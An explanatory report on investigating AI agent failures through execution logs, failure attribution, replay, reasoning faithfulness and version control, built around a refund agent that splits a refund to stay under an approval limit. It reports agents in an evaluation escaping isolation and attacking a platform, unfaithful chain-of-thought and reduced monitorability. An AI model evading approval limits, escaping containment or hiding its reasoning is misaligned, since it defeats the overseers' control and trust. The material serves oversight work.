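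Logging can also fail. AgentTrace lets the agent continue when logging fails, which is sensible for answering questions but means that refunds can go out unrecorded. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The retailer could instead have its software write a log entry before each refund and withhold the refund if the entry fails. Customers would then wait for their money whenever the log is down.

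If the agent and three employees share the login "customer-service", the payment system's record does not show which of them made a payment. Aaron Beardslee of the cybersecurity company Securonix tells IT Brew that companies should limit an agent through the permissions of the user account it runs under. Giving the agent its own account also makes its payments easy to identify.

An execution log may be incomplete when one company's agent passes a task to another's. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a courier's agent whether a coffee machine was damaged in transit. The retailer's log contains the question and the answer, but not the steps the courier's agent took to reach that answer. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a way to send a run's identifier with calls made through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that software on both sides can assign its log entries to the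 same run. Wang of TrueFoundry cautions that not every MCP product does this yet. The courier would also still have to share its log.

Companies may also keep only a random sample of runs to save storage. A 10% sample is enough to estimate how often the agent uses a tool, but it will usually lack the run a customer complains about. If the agent splits a refund over two conversations, the chance that the sample contains both is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The retailer could sample ordinary enquiries and keep every run with a refund. It would have to decide whether to keep each run after it ends, because the information OpenTelemetry recommends for sampling decisions at the start, such as the model and its supplier, doesn't show whether a refund will follow.

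Entries also disappear when their retention period ends. If the retailer deletes logs after 30 days and the agent pays the two halves of a refund 40 days apart, the log never contains both payments at the same time. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would not prevent this, because it covers only high-risk systems.

The retailer can find some of these gaps by comparing the log with the payment system's record. If the payment system lists 1,000 refunds under the agent's account and the log contains 994, six refunds are missing from the log. The comparison works only for actions that leave a record elsewhere. If the agent reads a customer's address through an unlogged channel, the payment system will have no record of it.

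### Whether anyone has altered the log

Even a complete log is of little use if someone can change it afterwards. An employee who wrote a faulty instruction may want to remove the evidence, and an agent with access to its own log could delete entries by mistake or by following instructions in a malicious document.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted. AgentTrace's files are called append-only because its own software only adds lines, but another program with write access could still edit them, so the storage system has to enforce the restriction. The agent's account should have no access to the log, and a separate program should write the entries.

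Hash chaining makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. The software calculates the hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

If someone changes the first refund in entry 6 from 175 to 75 euros, h(6) no longer matches the entry. Recalculating h(6) makes h(7) wrong, and so on to the end of the log. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The retailer therefore has to regularly send the latest hash to someone who cannot alter the log and whom the log's administrators cannot overrule, such as an outside auditor.

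The descriptions of logging systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed do not mention signatures or protection of this kind. They conclude that such a log is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it, which is a problem when a supplier keeps the log and its customer needs it as evidence.

Neither method can prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault in the refund tool returns "paid" for a payment that the bank rejected, the hash chain preserves the false result. Similarly, OpenTelemetry acknowledges that logging software may record the wrong model supplier when requests pass through an intermediary. A hash chain also cannot reveal an action that was never logged.

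### Full recording and personal data

The inputs and outputs that make a log useful also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A customer who reports a broken kettle may mention an illness, and the order lookup may return her home address. AgentTrace's contextual records can include the headers of web requests, which often contain access credentials, so an unfiltered log could give its readers access to the systems the agent uses. Wang and colleagues also warn that more detailed provenance records expose more private data.

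OpenTelemetry has become more cautious about recording prompts and outputs. Its older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed logging software to capture them as long as users could switch this off. The later edition says the software should not capture them unless users switch it on. It lets a company put the text directly in the spans, which suits test environments, or keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes of text.

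The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose, and lets customers have their data erased in certain cases. But an investigator would like to keep everything, since nobody knows in advance which run will matter. The retailer could compromise by keeping the agent version, account, order number and amounts for longer than the conversations. It could then still find split refunds after deleting the messages, but could no longer see what each customer had asked for. This shorter record also needs a deletion date, because the order number can still be used to identify the customer.

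Deleting a message from an entry in a hash-chained log breaks the chain. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the message in separate storage and putting only its hash in the log. When it deletes the message, the hash stays and the chain remains valid. But someone could guess a short message, such as a name or postcode, and check the guess against the hash. The software should therefore add a long random value to each message before calculating the hash, store that value with the message, and delete both together.

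## What can be learned from an execution log

The execution log of order 114 contains two refunds of 175 euros and no approval. The retailer will want to know what the agent did, which step caused the failure, and why the agent took that step. If the log is complete and unaltered, it shows what the agent did. To find the cause, the retailer has to compare the run with a hypothetical one in which the agent did something else. The agent's reasons are even harder to establish, because the log contains at most what the model wrote about them.

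### What the agent did

A program can check order 114 simply by adding up the refunds and looking for an approval. Many other rules are written only as sentences in the agent's instructions, and no one can check thousands of logs against them by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a program that automates this check.

1. The program converts each log into a standard form that contains the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all messages in order.
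2. A language model extracts the explicit rules from the instructions, such as required confirmations and forbidden sequences of tool calls. It also predicts which calls the task needs.
3. A language model compares the log with each group of rules and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. The program calculates a weighted average but caps it at the lowest score among the most important groups, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide a serious violation.

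In one log, an airline customer with seven reservations suspects that she has booked some flights by mistake. The agent finds two conflicting reservations and cancels them. The benchmark τ²-bench gives this run full marks because the database ends in the correct state. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100. The agent had made comments, for example that the itinerary now made more sense, and it had repeatedly combined a message to the customer with a tool call, which its instructions forbid. It also did not look up the reservations again after cancelling them, but that step comes from a plan AgentPex predicted, so skipping it did not necessarily break a written rule.

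Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench logs from three models. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Most of that model's violations were minor, since 449 of the 723 across all its runs were messages combined with tool calls. More seriously, o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity. The three models had similar success rates, so a company that looked only at final results would have had no reason to avoid o4-mini.

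A log also doesn't reveal every wrong result. When Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for the agent's messages to predict which runs had failed, the AUROC was 0.68 (guessing gives 0.5). With a threshold of 65 points, the score flagged 48% of the failed runs. They acknowledge that errors in the final database state often aren't visible in the conversation. For example, if the retailer's agent refunds the wrong one of two similar orders, the log contains a valid call and a successful payment.

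The evidence that AgentPex's warnings are correct is limited. Human annotators checked 13 of them, all from telecom tasks, and confirmed every one. But even if 21% of such warnings were false, a sample of 13 would include no false warnings about 5% of the time. The checks cost about two US cents per log, or roughly $1,900 a year for 100,000 cases, but the company still needs people to review the logs that AgentPex flags.

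Checking each step also finds faults that a check of the result misses. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests language models on runs with deliberately inserted faults. A model that judged only the outcome detected 34% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool, while models that examined every step detected all of them. Fixed rules detected none of these runs but detected every case in which the agent had skipped a required condition, so a company has reason to use both fixed rules and models that examine every step. Inserted faults may be easier to detect than those that occur in ordinary use.

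### Why an error appears later than its cause

A violation often becomes visible several steps after the decision that led to it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table from the web. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in tenth place, and counted the film below it instead. At step 19, the system repeated the result of that faulty comparison and answered five films, when the correct answer was six.

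The log of order 114 has the same structure. The refunds first exceed the limit at entry 8, where the refund tool did what the call requested. The model requested this second payment at entry 7, but it had already chosen at entry 5 to pay 175 euros and not to ask staff for approval. The instruction to "resolve in one contact", which may have influenced that choice, was part of the input to every model call. Blocking the payment at entry 8 would enforce the limit but would not correct the choice at entry 5.

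To identify one step as the cause, investigators need a definition. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, propose one based on a hypothetical correction. They replace the action at one step with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust what follows. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then step t is a decisive error if

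Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. For order 114, the retailer could correct entry 5 by having the agent request approval for 350 euros, or entry 7 by having it ask staff about the remaining 175 euros, since the first payment was within the limit. Entry 5 is the decisive error because it comes first.

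### How well language models find the faulty step

Failure attribution means finding the step, or the agent in a group, that caused a failure. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for it, Who&When, from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. The systems had tried to answer questions that often required web research. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the decisive error in each log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. The experts didn't rerun the systems with the errors corrected, so the labels are informed opinions about what would have happened.

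In 2025, GPT-4o did best at identifying the responsible agent when it received the whole log at once, and was right in 53.5% of cases. It did best at identifying the exact step when it went through the log step by step, and was right in 14.2% of cases. On the shorter runs, it found the correct step less often with the whole log than it would have by choosing at random.

Results have improved since, mainly through better methods. DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, first records which earlier steps each step took information from. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and a language model chooses the decisive step. The table shows each method's results on Who&When using the same model, GLM-5.2.

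| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half of the log with the error | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A 2026 model given the whole log at once still rarely finds the exact step, so most of the improvement seems to come from analyzing dependencies. DeFA's advantage almost disappears if an answer within three steps of the correct one is good enough, but that tolerance is generous because many of the runs have ten steps or fewer. An investigator might as well read the whole log when it is as short as the one for order 114.

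A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that failed as a result, so the location of each error is known. On 300 of the text-based runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of cases, while a model given the whole log did so in 69.7%. The task is probably easier because an inserted error stands out in an otherwise sound run. The retailer's failures won't come with a single inserted error, so the lower scores on the original benchmark are probably a better guide.

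TRAIL, a benchmark that Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) developed at the software company Patronus AI, tests whether a model can find all the errors in a log. It contains 148 logs in OpenTelemetry's format, from agents that searched for information or repaired software. Four annotators marked 841 errors in them. The main measure is joint accuracy, which *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines as the share of annotated errors for which a model correctly identifies both the location and the category, out of 21 categories.

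The best model in the original test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the search logs and 5.0% on the software logs, or about 11% overall. It located 54.6% of the errors in the search logs, so it often found an error but misclassified it. The length of the logs was part of the difficulty. The search logs averaged about 287,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the full software logs were too long for three of the eight models.

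These models are now old, and a more recent test also used an old model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on 143 of TRAIL's logs, never identified the exact step and came within two steps on 18% of the logs. These results are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a related benchmark of 1,000 research-agent logs, on which GPT-5.4 identified the first error in 14.9% of cases. Running the model inside Claude Code, a program for coding agents, raised this to 17.5%.

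Automatic attribution is more reliable across many runs than for a single run. In one system with several agents, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The retailer could use such a tool to check whether most failures start in the policy search or in the refund decision. The tool's results alone wouldn't justify blaming a particular step for a particular customer's complaint.

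### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

A counterfactual replay tests a diagnosis by changing one thing in a recorded run and letting the agent continue from there. If the retailer suspects that "resolve in one contact" caused the split refund, it could use a replay to check.

1. It restores the text that the model received, and mock versions of its systems, to their state just before entry 5.
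2. It lets the agent continue 20 times without any change and counts the split refunds.
3. It removes the instruction, lets the agent continue another 20 times from the same point and counts again.

If the agent splits the refund 12 times with the instruction and once without it, the instruction very probably makes splitting more likely in this case. Chance would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand tests. A single replay without the instruction would prove little, because the agent avoids splitting the refund in eight of the 20 continuations that keep it.

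Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used repeated runs to check whether language models identify the steps that matter. They worked with agents that repair software, because ordinary tests can decide whether a repair succeeded. For each failed run, they rebuilt the state after various steps and had the agent continue from there, usually between 8 and 32 times. The share of successful continuations estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is

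loss(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before it searched for the wrong part of the program, and in none of the 32 started just after. The search changed nothing in the software, but the agent pursued a wrong diagnosis from then on. In 35 of 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the success rate likewise came no later than the agent's first edit.

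Four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then read the logs of the 47 runs to find the first mistake in each. They named a step in 162 of their 188 answers and reported no mistake in the other 26. At 66% of the named steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Only seven answers identified the step where it fell most. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs that the researchers had mixed in.

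Replay doesn't always reveal the decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, there was no single decisive step because the chance of success declined over several. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it identified the exact step with the largest loss in only 28% of repetitions. Small losses are also hard to measure. With 16 continuations before and after a step, a real drop in the chance of success from 30% to 20% would look like no change or a rise about a third of the time.

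The measurements were nevertheless useful for deciding when to start again. For 30 failed runs, Shen and colleagues used them to choose when to abandon each run, then restarted the agent with the steps it had left. It succeeded in 39% of these new attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. In a separate calculation, starting again at the step a language model had named reduced the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

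However, replay takes a lot of computation. The study needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, and the researchers could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the rest printed values that changed each time. They tested two models from one family on one set of programming tasks, with no network access. The retailer would also have to simulate the customer and the payment system, because continuing with the real payment system would pay out real money. The replay would then have the weaknesses of any other simulation. It would also be misleading if the supplier had changed the model since the original run.

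### What written reasoning reveals

Replay can show that an instruction affects an agent's choice, but not how the model made that choice. To learn how, investigators often read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer or call a tool. This reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that influenced the result.

The model's written reasoning may not be faithful, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. Factors that affect the next output don't have to appear in the reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers also doesn't necessarily reward a complete account of how the model reached them. In entry 5, the model could write that a quick refund is best for the customer without mentioning that 175 euros is just below the limit.

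*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025. Multiple-choice questions may also be a hard test of faithfulness, because a model can use a hint without writing it down, whereas it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation.

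Newer models do not necessarily write more informative reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, the degree to which someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Many business users see only a summary of the reasoning. If the summary leaves out a sentence about the 200-euro limit, the retailer's log won't contain that sentence even if the model wrote it.

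Written reasoning is therefore more useful when it contains something suspicious than when it doesn't. If the model wrote that two smaller payments would avoid approval, the retailer would have a specific diagnosis to test by replay. The retailer would have only weak evidence that the limit played no part if the limit doesn't appear in the reasoning.

### Explanations based on actions and evidence

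An investigator can also explain a run without relying on the model's stated reasons, by comparing each action with the information available to the agent at that point. This shows whether the agent had grounds for an action, but those grounds may not have influenced it. Wang and colleagues note that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn this comparison into a procedure. A language model divides the user's request into requirements that a reader can check separately. For each requirement and each step, the procedure then records three things:

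- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
- whether the agent's own earlier text supports this;
- whether a result from a tool or another outside source supports it.

The three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, each with a label. Suppose the second refund on order 114 had failed, but the agent told the customer that her 350 euros were on their way. If nothing in the log supported this, the report would label the claim "ungrounded". If the log contained the evidence but the agent acted as though the matter were still open, the report would label the evidence as missed. Fixed rules assign the labels and discard any finding that doesn't refer to an actual log entry. A language model then turns the structured report into a readable explanation.

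Vineis and colleagues tested the procedure on 548 logs of agents that answered questions using tools. For 32 of these logs, a human annotator prepared a reference report. The procedure's reports correctly reproduced an average of 81.6% of the reference entries, compared with 6.1% for reports that a language model wrote in one go. Any error in an entry made the whole entry count as wrong. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small, so a larger model might do better without the procedure.

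The results for readable explanations matter more to a manager who might paste a log into a chatbot and ask what happened. Human evaluators judged 46% of the explanations that the language model wrote directly from the log to be unfaithful to it, but none of the 32 based on the procedure's reports. A second language model was a poor check on overall quality, approving 83% of the directly written explanations when people approved only 22%.

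The procedure would probably not have found the fault in order 114. Its requirements come from the user's request, and the customer received the 350 euros she had asked for. To detect the missing approval, the retailer would have to add its own policy to the requirements. Vineis and colleagues also stress that their procedure can explain only what is in the log and does not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

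### Two investigations of OpenAI's agents

Two incidents in 2026 involved agents operated by OpenAI itself, not agents that a business had set up for routine tasks. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Stored records thus let outsiders work out which agents had communicated and how many had taken part. METR was more cautious about motives, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

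The other incident involved an OpenAI agent on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Weeks passed between the event, its discovery and the notification. A log doesn't shorten such a delay unless a person or a program checks it, and after a long delay the log may already have been deleted.

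## What a version history shows and what a rollback restores

The log of order 114 lists the agent as version 3.2. The retailer needs a version history to learn what that version contained and how it differed from version 3.1. With the same history, the retailer can restore version 3.1 within minutes, but the customer still has both payments of 175 euros.

### What an agent version contains

Version 3.2 of the refund agent could consist of the following parts.

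| Part | Entry in version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's exact identifier, including any date |
| Instructions | The full text, including "Resolve in one contact" |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, approval request and customer message, each with its description |
| Permissions | Account `refund-agent`, at most 200 euros per refund call |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum number of steps |
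| Data sources | The collection of policies, as it stood on a given date |
| Memory | The agent's notes from earlier conversations, if it keeps any |

Tool descriptions belong in the list because the model reads them when it chooses a tool. If a developer changes a description from "issues a refund" to "issues a full or partial refund", the tool's code stays the same, but the model may start to issue partial refunds more often.

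Each part can also have its own history. *AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps version histories for an agent's prompts, tools, memory and working environments. This lets the retailer restore one tool without changing anything else. But to reconstruct the agent that handled order 114, the retailer also needs a record of which versions ran together.

### From one changed line to a release

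Software developers have long used version control for program code, and the same steps work for an agent's instructions.

1. A developer changes a line and saves the result as a commit, a stored state with an author, a time and a reason for the change.
2. Software compares the new state with the old one and displays the lines that differ. Developers call this a difference view, or diff.
3. A second person reviews the difference and approves or rejects it.
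4. In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if no problems appear.
5. If problems do appear, the company rolls everyone back to the earlier version.

The difference view for version 3.2 could look like this, with a minus sign for the deleted line and a plus sign for the new one.

```
  Look up the order before you issue a refund.
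- Resolve each request as quickly as you can.
+ Resolve in one contact.
  Tell the customer when to expect the money.
```

The difference view shows a reviewer exactly what changed, but not the rule that the new line conflicts with. According to the log, the 200-euro limit came from policy P-12, which the agent looked up during the run. The reviewer would have to remember that policy to notice the conflict.

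A staged release may not reveal the fault either. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 cases a year, 2% of them concern refunds above 200 euros, and version 3.2 splits 60% of those. If the retailer gives version 3.2 to 5% of its customers for two weeks, that version will handle about 190 cases and split an average of 2.3 refunds. The chance that it splits none is about 10% (0.988^192). If it splits one, someone has to look for it, because every step in the log has the status "ok".

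Staged releases also have to deal with runs already under way. If the retailer changed the instructions while a customer was waiting for a reply, the agent would handle part of her case under each version. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic avoided this with its research tool by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifting traffic to the new one. They also cite a recommended sequence in which a new version goes through replayed cases, an isolated test environment, a small share of real traffic and an independent review before wider release. The plan includes criteria for a rollback. The sequence is sensible, but nobody has yet evaluated how well it works.

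A manager can attribute new behaviour to a single changed line in the history, and expect restoring the old line to bring back the old behaviour, only if three conditions hold. The history must cover everything that influences the agent, the same version must keep behaving in the same way, and nobody can have changed the agent without leaving a record. It is even harder to predict before release what the new line will do.

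### Parts that change without a new version

A company that rents its model doesn't control how the supplier runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, one of them sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

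The other two faults began in late August. An incorrect setting occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. None of this would have appeared in a customer's version history. A retailer that used Sonnet 4 would have recorded the same model, instructions and settings in July and in September.

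Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its public status page, that it had identified the causes.

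Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar case involving the settings and software around the model in its programming agent Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It told users about the change, and most kept the new default, but after complaints it restored the higher setting on 7 April. Because a vendor can change a default, a company should write the value into its own configuration, even if it is happy with the current one.

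On 26 March, Anthropic released another change, meant to delete the model's old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public.

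Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, found signs of the decline in execution logs. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and reported that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms match closely. The retailer could check for a similar decline on a smaller scale by running the same simulated tasks every week on an unchanged version. If the pass rate falls by more than chance would explain, the retailer has reason to suspect a cause outside its version history.

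Some unversioned parts belong to the company itself. If someone in the legal department edits policy P-12 and raises the limit to 300 euros, the agent will receive the new text on its next search, even though nobody has released a new version of the agent. An agent with memory can also change its own later behaviour, because it writes notes in one conversation and reads them in the next. The retailer can put policies under the same version control as the instructions, but it can't review every note that way because the agent may write hundreds a day.

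### Why one version can give different outputs

Even if nothing changes, the same version can respond to the same message in different ways. The main cause is sampling, which the temperature setting controls. The model gives every possible next token i a score z(i), and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If there are only two tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

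In practice, language models often give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment with the model Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that temperature and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

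The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 on a computer, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gave exactly the same result. It concluded that the common explanation for the differences, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete.

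The missing factor is the number of requests the server processes together. For speed, the software groups requests from different users into batches, and it adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The scores for one customer's message can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model.

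These tiny differences don't matter in most of the retailer's cases, because they can change a choice only when two tokens have almost the same score. But if asking staff and refunding 175 euros had been that close in the run for order 114, other people's requests could have affected which one the agent chose. Exact repeatability would help an investigator reproduce the run, if the retailer ran the model itself or its supplier offered this option. It would not make the agent more reliable, because a repeatable agent may still split the refund when a customer words her request slightly differently, and if it splits a refund once, it will do so every time it receives exactly that input.

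Because outputs vary, the retailer should describe a version by how often it does something over repeated runs.

### Predicting the effect of a changed line

A difference view is most useful for parts that software enforces. If the refund limit in the payment software rises from 200 to 500 euros, a reader knows that the agent can now issue larger refunds. Ge and colleagues describe a tool, AgentRiskBOM, that compares the permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies of two versions to show reviewers how the agent's authority has changed. The tool does not enforce the reviewers' decision, so that requires a separate mechanism.

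The effect of a changed instruction is much harder to predict, even for the company that built the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic found no decline in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with the model on 16 April 2026.

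Anthropic then investigated complaints about quality by testing the agent with individual lines of its instructions removed, a method called ablation. In a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. According to the account, the line reduced quality in combination with other changes to the instructions, which makes the effect even harder to predict. A reviewer who approved each change separately could have missed the problem.

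This case supports testing every change to the text, but that can require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 92%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about 1,050 independent runs of each version. Testing 40 lines one at a time would take about 42,000 runs, plus the runs with all lines in place. The retailer can't also test all 780 pairs of lines that could interact, so it should focus on scenarios where the new line could conflict with an existing rule. For "resolve in one contact", these are the cases that require the customer to wait.

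Deleting an old safeguard can also have unexpected effects. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the compiler bug described above. A commit should therefore record why a line exists as well as what it contains, so that a later developer is less likely to delete an instruction because it looks redundant.

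Automatic tests after each change create work, because people have to judge what each alert means. Ge and colleagues describe a four-month pilot in which developers made 14 changes because of evaluation findings. The alerts included eight genuine regressions, 12 borderline cases and three false alarms.

### Changes that bypass review

A version history is a record of authorised changes only if everyone has to use it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok is a consumer product, but its instructions work in the same way as an enterprise agent's.

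According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone made an unauthorised change to the instructions of the Grok account that answers posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI had a review process for such changes, which the person bypassed. The company did not name that person.

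In an earlier incident, in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that described Elon Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. These explanations come from the company, which has an interest in blaming an individual, and none of the three reports mentions independent confirmation.

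After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders only if Grok receives the same text, and it does not prevent an authorised change from going wrong. In July 2025, xAI had to remove another directive after Grok produced antisemitic and other toxic posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to the instructions appeared to have encouraged the posts.

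The retailer has a more ordinary version of this problem if a manager can edit the agent's instructions in the supplier's web console. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping prompts outside the program code. People can then change a prompt without changing the program, but those changes may go unreviewed unless prompts have their own review process.

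The most effective remedy is to make the live agent load its configuration only from the approved version and to give no employee permission to edit the live copy. The software can also hash the instructions at the start of each run, log the result and compare it with the hash of the approved text. If someone inserts a line at 3:15 in the morning, the next run's hash won't match. Ge and colleagues mention a customer-management system that links such cryptographic identifiers to approvals and release times, but they point out that these records don't show that anyone tested the change.

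### Restoring the agent's configuration

Once the retailer discovers the split refund, it can return the agent to version 3.1 without first knowing the cause. In September 2025, Anthropic withdrew a suspect change for Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on that model. Being able to act before the investigation ends is one of the main advantages of a version history.

A full rollback also removes any improvements in version 3.2. If that version fixed the agent's handling of postcodes, the old fault will return. The retailer could instead remove only "resolve in one contact", but that would create a new version, 3.3, which nobody has tested.

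The rollback may also be incomplete or slow. If the supplier has retired the model that version 3.1 used, the retailer can restore the old instructions but not the old agent. Reversing a change takes longer if the software runs in several places. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025, finished on its own platform and Google's on 16 September, and expected to finish on Amazon's by 18 September. The retailer should check the version number in new log entries before assuming that version 3.2 is no longer in use.

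### Restoring the agent's memory

Suppose the agent wrote itself a note after order 114 saying "Large refunds are fastest in two parts." Version 3.1 would also read this note and might continue to split refunds under the old instructions. To remove the note, the retailer needs a history of the agent's memory.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a history for agents that remember earlier conversations. Every time the agent writes to its memory, the software saves a snapshot of the whole memory for that user and application, with a short description of the change. A pointer marks the active snapshot, the only one the agent can read. To roll back, the software loads an earlier snapshot, moves the pointer to it and deletes all later versions.

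An operator can name the snapshot by its identifier, in which case the choice is exact. A user can also describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to go back to before a conversation about a trip to Paris. The software then ranks the descriptions twice, once by matching words and once by similarity of meaning, and combines the two rankings:

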